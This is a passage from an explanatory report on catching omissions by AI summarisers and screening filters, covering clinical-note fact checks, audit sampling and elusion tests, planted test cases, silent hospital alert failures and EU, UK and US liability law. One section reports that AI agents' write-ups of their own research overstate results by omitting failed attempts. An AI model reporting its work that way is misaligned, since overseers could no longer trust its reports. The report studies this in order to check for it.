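1. A model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists about 39 facts.
2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each remaining fact.
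4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and only 2.7% of the clean ones. When the model was instead given a single instruction to list and check the facts itself, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. That instruction, which the rewriting software had produced earlier, worked well only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. Using it cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it gives only a score, while the separate steps identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

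When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its performance improved only about a third as much as it did with separate checks. Averaging the separate answers also hid omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. In one test, at the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the faulty notes, while averaging caught 7.6%.

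Shin's open-ended reviewer may have done so well because each scenario paired the nodule with one dangerous finding, whereas Fox and colleagues' judges had to notice one missing fact among dozens, many of them less serious.

The step-by-step method resembles the way the researchers built their test, which could have given it an unfair advantage. However, a simpler fact-checking method with different instructions separated faulty from clean notes about as well. A doctor on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the doctor agreed with the step-by-step method every time.

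Real notes were harder to check. On 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the step-by-step method flagged 22.4% of those with no confirmed error, and the single instruction flagged 44.2%. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single instruction caught 32.2% of notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. If a clinic produced 1,000 notes and 154 had an omission, as in the scribe study, the single instruction would catch about 50 of the 154 at those rates and miss 104. It would also flag about 44 of the other notes.

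Both methods almost always missed a fact that was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks only at the medication section would not see it. The step-by-step method was also worse than ordinary judges at finding invented statements, because adding a false statement doesn't remove a true one. A clinic that used this method would still need a separate check for false statements.

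### AI agents' reports on their own work

AI agents also summarise their own work, often for someone who did not watch them do it. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that agents' write-ups of their own research overstated the results. A write-up can do this without saying anything false if it leaves out facts that would weaken its claims. Suppose an agent tries 20 ways to speed up a program and one of them works in a single run. If the report describes only that run, the user will not know that the result could be luck.

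The source here is the record of the agent's commands and their results, which may be thousands of lines long. A checker could list every failed test, changed file and abandoned attempt in that record, then look for each one in the report. Ordinary software could extract many of these events reliably, whereas a language model has to interpret a conversation to decide which facts it contains. The record would not show that the agent skipped a test it should have run, so the user also needs a list of required tests drawn up in advance.

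### Fields, links and reading the source first

Required fields in a summary also make omissions easier to notice. If every clinical note has a line for allergies, a reader can see when it is blank. AbsenceBench offers some indirect support, since markers helped models notice gaps, but it did not test people.

A required field can also lead an AI to invent something to fill it. Two of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' study invented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A template with a section for examination findings might encourage this, so it should allow "not examined" or "not discussed" as an answer. Fields also cover only what their designers expected. Shin's findings suggest adding an open request for any other serious information, so that filling in the fields doesn't become a narrow task.

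Linking each statement in a summary to its source makes inventions easier to find. The Home Office left these links out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. But links don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link. To help caseworkers find omissions, software could highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary used, so that they could look through the rest. This would work better for a five-page interview than for a fifty-page one, most of which would be unhighlighted.

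A checker that lists facts from the source could shorten that search by showing the caseworker each fact that seems to be missing from the summary, with its source passage. On current evidence, it would still miss most omissions. Caseworkers might also read less carefully because they believe a second system has already checked, as people often do with other automated aids.

Reading the source first is the most thorough remedy, and a doctor who has just seen the patient has in effect done so. For other readers, it can use up the time the summary was meant to save. Rickman notes that care records often span decades, so staff can't review everything, and that people have suffered avoidable harm because workers did not know important details in their records. An imperfect summary may be better than reading only the few pages staff have time for.

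An asylum interview is short enough to read in full, and a wrong refusal could send someone back to danger. A caseworker could read the transcript and list the facts that seem most important before opening the summary. They could then report any listed fact missing from the summary as a possible omission. These reports would give the Home Office evidence of omissions that an ordinary error inbox would rarely collect.

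## Finding the cases a filter wrongly cleared

A benefits office that reviews only flagged claims can't tell which of the claims its software cleared contain errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no analysis of the flagged cases can solve this problem. Suppose two offices have identical flagged claims and review results, but every cleared claim is correct in one office and contains an error in the other. A method that uses only the review results must set the same upper limit on the number of wrongly cleared claims for both offices, so the only safe limit is the total number of cleared claims.

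An office that wants a better answer has to look elsewhere, and the most direct place is an audit sample of the cleared claims.

### What a sample without misses can rule out

Suppose auditors examine n random cleared cases and find no problems. If a fraction p of all cleared cases are problems, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

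(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, auditors would have found at least one problem more than 95% of the time.

If a filter has cleared one million cases and a sample of 3,000 of them contains no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is one in 1,000, or up to about 1,000 misses in total. How bad that is depends on how many problems the filter caught. If staff found 50,000 problems among the flagged cases, the filter's sensitivity is at least 98%, but if they found 500, it could be as low as 33%.

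Auditors who report only their best estimate can badly mislead people. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents but misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it discards, so its sensitivity is 25%. A random sample of 100 discarded documents would contain no relevant ones about 5% of the time, making the best estimate of sensitivity 100%. With a sample of 30, this would happen about 40% of the time. Webber points out that people who check their own work therefore have an incentive to check less of it. Reporting the upper bound on missed documents removes that incentive, because a smaller sample makes the bound worse.

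### Elusion tests in legal document review

In American civil cases, each side often has to search its own files for documents the other side has requested. Lawyers call the documents that the search leaves out the "null set" and the share of these that are relevant "elusion". An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample.

The plaintiffs in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, a 2018 case in Illinois, asked for a random sample of the documents that the search terms had not returned. The defendants offered instead to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain kinds of documents were missing. The plaintiffs would then have had to argue about documents they had never seen. The judge sided with the plaintiffs and ordered the defendants to hand over any relevant documents found in the sample, according to CloudNine's *Court Sides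 with Plaintiff's Proposal, Orders Random Sample of the Null Set*.

Suppose lawyers find 9,000 relevant documents and discard 990,000. They then examine 3,000 of the discarded documents and find that five are relevant.

1. Elusion is 5 / 3,000, or about 0.17%.
2. The estimated number of missed documents is 990,000 × 5 / 3,000 = 1,650.
3. The estimated sensitivity is 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,650), or about 85%.

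Five is a small number, and another sample of the same size could easily have turned up three or eight. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.05% to 0.39%, or roughly 540 to 3,850 missed documents. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 70% to 94%.

Even if only a tiny share of the discarded documents are relevant, they can make up a large share of all the relevant documents, as with the cleared mammograms in Norway. If the lawyers had found only 500 relevant documents, the same elusion would mean a sensitivity of 23%.

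The usual sample sizes can also give false reassurance. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. For 990,000 documents, that margin is 19,800 documents, more than twice as many as the lawyers found. Grossman and Cormack argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

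Lawyers also need to sample from the documents excluded at every stage. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search that keeps 70% of relevant documents, software that keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers who keep 75% of what remains. Together, the three stages keep only 42% of the relevant documents. An audit of only the software's discards would miss those the keyword search had already removed. In an Illinois dispute that the law firm Sidley describes, the null set included both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had rejected.

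The count of 9,000 relevant documents also depends on human judgement. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate sensitivity.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If most misses have scores just below the threshold, auditors who take a simple random sample waste effort on cases that are almost certainly harmless. They can instead sample borderline cases more heavily, as long as they correct for the oversampling afterwards.

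| Score | Cleared cases | Sampled | Problems found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each borderline case in the sample represents 25 cleared cases, so the 20 problems represent 500. Each lower-scoring case represents 950. If the auditors ignored these weights, they would extrapolate from 20 problems in 3,000 cases to about 6,700 misses in the whole million.

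This sample gives a much better estimate of borderline misses, since a simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 150 borderline cases. But it is worse at ruling out cases the software wrongly cleared with high confidence. By the 3/n rule, finding no misses in 1,000 sampled lower-scoring cases still leaves up to 2,850 possible misses among all the lower-scoring cases, compared with about 1,000 for the simple random sample. An organisation that fears a type of fraud or weapon new to the software should keep a large share of its sample far from the threshold.

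### When the auditors make mistakes

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every problem they examine. If the lawyers' auditors recognise only 75% of relevant documents, dividing the estimate of 1,650 misses by 0.75 raises it to 2,200 and lowers the estimated sensitivity from 85% to 80%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the upper bound needs the same correction.

Estimating from an audit how many cases a filter missed requires the auditors' success rate on the kinds of case the filter misses, which may be much lower than their usual rate. In Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study, unaided readers caught fewer than half of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. If similar readers audited cleared mammograms, the estimate of missed cancers would have to be more than double the number they found.

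False alarms by auditors matter because real misses are rare. If auditors wrongly accept one irrelevant document in 1,000, they will add about three false finds to a sample of 3,000, and each counts as 330 documents in the estimate of what the filter missed. A second expert can recheck a handful of finds in minutes, which removes most of this error.

Auditors may also be too ready to agree with the software if they know it has cleared every case they are reviewing. Grossman and Cormack compare them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. Mixing in some unlabeled flagged cases prevents auditors from knowing which cases the software cleared.

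An audit's results apply only to the version of the filter that cleared the cases. If developers retrain the filter on the cases it missed, they need a fresh sample to test it, since the new version may only have memorized those cases.

### Published audits

Some recent audits in legal review and the screening of research papers are detailed enough to judge. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) uses data from a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, a language model screened papers by title and abstract, then an engineer rechecked a random sample without seeing the model's decisions. Both audits sampled from all cases, whether flagged or cleared.

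| Screening method | Audit sample | Relevant cases in the sample | Share the method kept (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI on legal documents | 1,000 | 73 | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) |
| Older machine learning plus contract lawyers, same documents | 1,000 | 73 | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Language model on research papers | 322 | 53 | 96.2% (about 87–99.5%) |

Cormack and Grossman found that generative AI appeared to miss far fewer documents in the legal results mostly because contract lawyers had the final say in the older process but not in the newer one. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert auditor considered relevant, so the older process could not have kept much more than 66% of them with any software. When Cormack and Grossman gave the lawyers the final say over both tools' selections, the older tool kept 64% of the relevant documents and generative AI kept 59.5%.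 Without the lawyers, the older tool kept 97.2%, but it selected about three-quarters of the collection to do so.

An audit that records only the final result can lead an organisation to replace the wrong part of its process. Some of the disagreement over relevance may not reflect error. When one expert judged the same documents twice, only 60% to 81% of the documents marked relevant at least once were marked relevant both times, depending on the topic.

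The research screening looks better, but its percentage is based on two excluded papers out of 53, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%.

State auditors provide similar evidence by reviewing random food-benefit cases every month, and platforms do so by sampling views to estimate prevalence.

### Planted test cases

Random samples are inefficient when problems are rare. In the lawyers' collection, a sample would need about 28,000 documents to include 300 relevant ones. An organisation can instead create 300 cases with known problems and send them through the filter. If the filter flags all 300, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate for such cases below 1%.

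The point where planted cases enter the system determines what the test measures. Suppose an airport sends 200 scans containing hidden knives through its baggage software. The software raises an alarm on 180, and operators stop 162 of those bags. The filter missed 20 knives and the operators missed 18, so together they caught 81%. If the airport had put the scans straight into the operators' queue, it would have measured only how well people respond to alarms, about 90%, and learned nothing about the filter. When the software is only an advisory aid, testing whether people still search for themselves requires planting a problem that the software doesn't flag.

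Planted cases test a filter only on what somebody thought to plant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe tests in which developers alter known relevant texts, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding spelling errors, and count how many altered versions get past the filter. The results apply only to those kinds of alteration. Similarly, a filter that catches every planted kitchen knife may still miss a ceramic one. Planted cases also don't show how many real problems the filter has missed, because the organisation chose how many to plant.

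Test cases need careful handling in live systems. A made-up report of child abuse should not lead to a caseworker visiting somebody's home, and operators who learn to recognise test cases may respond well only to those.

### Complaints, later outcomes and second filters

Some misses come to light without an audit. A claimant complains about an underpayment, or a patient with a cleared X-ray is later diagnosed with lung cancer. These reports are useful because they don't depend on the filter, but they mostly reveal errors that hurt someone who notices them, and hardly anyone complains about being overpaid. Complaints therefore give only a minimum count of misses, and they may fall just because people have given up complaining.

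Linking cleared cases to later records is more systematic. A hospital could check a cancer registry for everyone whose X-ray its software had cleared. The results may take years, and by then the hospital may be using different software. Specialists would also have to re-examine each X-ray to tell a missed cancer from one that developed later.

A second filter can find wrongly cleared cases faster. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening methods all rejected the same 209 research records. A later run with another language model picked out 13 of them. People needed to re-examine only those 13, and found two that deserved a full reading, but nobody knows whether the other 196 included more.

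If two methods work independently, their overlap can indicate how many problems both missed. Suppose a port's filter leads inspectors to 80 contaminated consignments, while random inspections and buyers' complaints reveal 60. If 48 consignments are in both groups, the filter caught 80% of those 60, so its 80 finds suggest a total of about 100. The two methods found 92 between them, so both missed about eight. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a more elaborate version of this estimate to decide when reviewers can stop searching, and the method worked well in simulations. But if both methods miss the same difficult cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of remaining problems too low.

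### Hospital alerts that stopped without notice

A filter or alert can also stop working. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which silenced alerts.

One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts then fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new patients started it under the new code.

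Nobody noticed until February 2013, when Wright was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The team used periods when the rule worked to estimate how many alerts to expect, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. By this estimate, 9,774 of 33,293 expected alerts were missing.

The discovery led the team to plot the daily volume of all 201 active alerts. One graph clearly showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, although similar reminders for other ages had continued. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status by mistake, without specifying any values, so the rule could never be true. Over 850 days, about 176,708 alerts failed to appear. The number of children affected was much smaller, because the same alert could appear several times in one visit.

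The hospital's written change log had no record of the edit, and the automatic log had a fault, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost at once. In one, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The contrast matters because hospitals depend heavily on users to report malfunctions. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had experienced malfunctions, 24 had learned of some from users, and only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The respondents were not a representative sample, but *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine more cases from various organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

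Volume monitoring takes little work because nobody has to judge individual cases. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a dashboard for a model that suppressed some reminders about shingles vaccination. The dashboard tracked the daily number of reminders and the percentage suppressed, so staff could investigate unusual changes.

How quickly the absence of an alert becomes suspicious depends on how often the alert normally appears. If it appears three times a day on average, chance will produce a day without one about 5% of the time. The lead alert normally appeared about 200 times a day, so even a few hours without one on a weekday would have been suspicious. An alert that normally appears three times a year could fail for a year before its absence meant much, so a hospital should test it with fictitious patients. Monitoring alert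 volume also reveals only changes, so it won't expose an alert that has never worked and may not expose a filter that has always missed 30% of problems.

### Costs, and problems too rare to audit

Audits take the time of people who could be reviewing flagged cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which a court awarded about $398,000 for 3,621 hours of document review, or $110 an hour. At that rate, auditing 3,000 documents at one a minute would cost about $5,500. Auditing 3,000 benefit claims could cost far more if each required an interview. Costs also multiply when an organisation wants separate answers, because each answer needs its own sample. A hospital that needs the same assurance for each of its ten scanners has to examine ten samples.

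When problems are rare, a large enough sample may cost too much to audit. The table shows how many of one million cleared cases auditors would have to examine, without finding a problem, to rule out a given number of misses with 95% confidence.

| Misses to rule out | Cases to examine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | About 3,000 |
| 100 or more | About 29,500 |
| 10 or more | About 259,000 |
| Any | 950,000 |

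Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no sampling method can avoid this basic relationship, even if auditors choose each case in light of the previous results and know the truth about every flagged case. An organisation can do better only by making an assumption about where the misses are, such as that none have very low scores, and the assumption may be wrong.

A random audit that rules out 1,000 overpayments in a million claims might be enough for a food-benefit office. Finding no bombs in a random audit would give an airport almost no reassurance, because a single miss could kill hundreds of people. The airport would learn more from planting fake bombs and from using a second scanner that works on a different principle, though neither could prove that the filter misses nothing.

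Audits also fail when an examiner can't recognise a miss. Rereading a report of suspected child abuse won't help if the report contains no sign of the abuse. Williams argues that sampling statistics don't apply to AI-written legal documents because, unlike in document review, there is no fixed collection of relevant items to count. That seems too strong for the tool as a whole, since a court could redo the research for a random sample of documents and estimate how often the tool leaves out an important ruling. But that estimate would not tell a lawyer whether a particular document omits one.

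## Legal responsibility for cases no person reviewed

When an audit or an injury reveals a problem that a filter missed, the operator can often truthfully say they never saw the case. But someone chose the filter, set its threshold and decided how many staff to hire. Two European Union laws are relevant to who should be held responsible. The AI Act sets requirements for certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people about whom software makes decisions. Both give more protection to people whom a filter wrongly rejects than to people hurt by something it wrongly let through.

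### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists the abilities that overseers must have, and the table applies four of them to a screening filter.

| What overseers must be able to do | Flagged case | Cleared case that nobody sees |
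|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | They can compare the flag with the evidence | They need an audit sample or some other outside evidence |
| Stay aware of automation bias | This may make them question the flag | This can't help, because they have nothing to question |
| Override the output | They can dismiss the flag | They can do so only if they can find the case |
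| Stop the system | This prevents further wrong flags | This prevents further wrong clearances but recovers no earlier case |

Article 14 requires people to oversee the system, not to review every case, so an employer doesn't break it merely by letting software clear cases that nobody reads. But staff who can't examine any cleared cases would struggle to detect a filter's most serious malfunctions, so there is a good argument that effective oversight requires something like an audit sample.

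The article's strictest rule guards against errors of commission. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not require anyone to check for matches the system missed.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and report it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An organisation that looks only at flagged cases may never have such a reason. Organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. In breast screening, six months would be too short, since a missed cancer may take a year or more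 to appear.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on training, so organisations must support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

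### Which filters count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems simply by requiring a person to take part. Software that sorts visa documents into folders may be exempt, but not if it hides documents or labels some as less useful. The draft classifies a background-check tool as high-risk when its results can exclude job applicants before anyone reads their files. It also classifies software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

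The draft treats summaries more leniently. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. This review may leave little time saved, but a handler who relies on the summary instead could refuse a claim because the summary left out a diagnosis. The developer might already have treated the software as exempt from Article 14. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final guidelines, so it could still tighten this exemption.

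### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

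The leading case on Article 22, the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. According to the judgment, SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

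The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. The National Law Review reports that the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A low score from SCHUFA led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. An organisation therefore can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Cases are harder to decide when staff follow low scores often but not nearly always.

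The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. A draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Britain has loosened its version of the EU rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions without one of the EU's three justifications, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which should prevent employers from relying on an employee who approves every rejection without reading it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but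 don't have to follow it.

### An applicant or claimant whom software screens out

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them and a recruiter reads only the top 100 applications. The recruiter makes no judgement about the applicant ranked 900th, whose rejection depends entirely on the ranking. The employer might still argue that the recruiter made the decision by choosing where to stop. However, the GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so Article 22 probably applies. If the software's supplier produced the ranking, the SCHUFA ruling could make the supplier answerable as well.

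The employer might justify the ranking as necessary for a contract, since nobody has time to read 2,000 applications. It would then have to offer human review to those who asked. If 20 of the 1,900 unread applicants asked, a person would review only their applications, and any good candidates among the other 1,880 would still be missed. The right to human review helps individuals who know about it, but it does not replace an audit sample.

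A benefits office that lets software refuse claims would need a law authorising this, with safeguards for claimants, unless another exception applied. If the software only flags a claim and an official investigates it properly, the final refusal is not solely automated. But the flag may delay the claimant's money for months, and that delay could itself be a significant effect.

Other claimants suffer when the software fails to flag their case. If a caseworker sets a household's benefit too low and the software clears the file, the household can appeal against the amount. But a person made the decision on the amount, so Article 22 gives the household no obvious right to challenge the software's failure to catch the mistake.

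### Workday and the evidence that applicants lack

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American case on automated screening. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had made them. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on age, race and disability.

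Workday, like SCHUFA, says its customers make the decisions. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age discrimination claims together. She reasoned that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought the court could test whether the system disadvantaged older applicants regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of people who live outside the state, but dismissed some others.

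More than 15,000 people have joined the age case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

To belong to the group, applicants must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. That may be true, but applicants who receive only a rejection email cannot tell whether the AI assessed them. The employer and Workday hold the records that could show whether it did.

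Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore doesn't prove that AI was involved. But this comparison can't rule out that the AI had an effect, because people joined the case after failing to get jobs and so would describe rejection or silence at both groups of employers. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded with and without each feature. The data that the applicants' lawyers obtained can't be used for this test because it doesn't include ages.

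### When the person hurt is a third party

Suppose a thief steals a pensioner's savings and moves the money through a company whose accountants use AI to detect money laundering. The software clears the payments, so nobody examines them. Article 22 doesn't help the pensioner, because the software made no decision about her. It assessed only people who were glad to be cleared, and she may never learn of the assessment.

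Article 14 may not help her either. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an accounting firm that uses such software to meet its own legal obligations is not acting for the police, so the software doesn't count as high-risk under the law-enforcement category. Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in general, but even where it applies, it contains no right to compensation.

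Software that clears a patient's mammogram, by contrast, does make a decision about her, so Article 22 of the GDPR may apply. The article sets tighter limits on decisions based on health data. But the right to contest a decision is of little use to a patient who has been told she is healthy, because she has little reason to question the result.

People in these positions usually must rely on ordinary liability law. They may need to show that someone owed them a duty of care, acted unreasonably and caused the harm. Causation is especially difficult to prove when no person saw the case, because a court has to decide what a reviewer would have done.

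Suppose a hospital's filter wrongly withheld 100 mammograms that showed cancer, and its radiologists would have caught 46 of the cancers if they had seen the images. Unaided readers caught the same share of unmarked cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' study. English courts generally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. On the average rate alone, each woman's chance of detection was below 50%, so all 100 could lose their claims, even though the filter had harmed nearly half of them. An expert's opinion on a particular image could change the result for that woman, but it would have to show that her cancer was easier to see than most.

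### Operator, deployer or developer

Blaming an operator for a case that a filter withheld would punish someone who could not have acted and leave the filter unchanged. Operators can still fairly answer for what they knew. If an insurance investigator notices that the software keeps clearing fraudulent claims from one address and tells nobody, they share responsibility for the next one. Operators are closest to the work and often have the training to recognise a problem, but they have less reason to check the software if they can always blame it. In one experiment, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors.

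The deployer, the organisation that uses the software, has more control. It usually chooses the threshold, sets staffing and keeps the savings. It also holds the cleared cases, so it can audit them. Some lawmakers have favoured holding the deployer responsible. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

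Even a sensible threshold leaves some problems unflagged. Inspecting the low-risk food consignments at the port in the earlier example would cost £4.5 million and prevent about £900,000 of harm. A court that asked only whether the port had acted reasonably might find that it had, and the people harmed by the ten contaminated consignments would then get nothing. If the port had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, it would owe about £1 million. The victims would be compensated, but the port would leave the threshold where it was because inspection would cost much more.

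Inspecting the medium-risk band, by contrast, would prevent far more harm than it costs, so a port that skipped those inspections to save on staff would find that hard to defend under either rule.

Developers often know most about what their software misses, and they can correct a fault for every customer at once. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and few of them could test it as thoroughly as Workday can. In the SCHUFA case, the lender could not explain a score whose calculation it had never seen, which is another reason to hold developers responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program may be able to claim compensation without proving the developer was careless.

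A filter that misses 2% of cancers, as its developer said it would, is not obviously defective. The developer may not control the threshold or the number of reviewers, and its test results may not hold for a customer's cases. If knowing the miss rate were enough to make a developer liable, developers would have a reason not to measure it. A better rule would hold them responsible for weaknesses that reasonable testing would have found, and for failing to tell customers about any they did find.

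These positions are compatible if each party answers for what it controlled. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the Act focuses too heavily on developers to properly address design and context as causes of automation bias. A hospital can make a developer's careful warnings ineffective by giving each radiologist twice as many images to read.

When responsibility is divided among several organisations, they can blame one another while the victim has no access to the records that would show who was right. A legislature could let the victim claim the full amount from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the developer. The victim would not have to prove whether the model or the threshold was at fault. This would work less well for small deployers whose contracts prevent them from recovering anything, so the law might also have to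 limit those contract terms.
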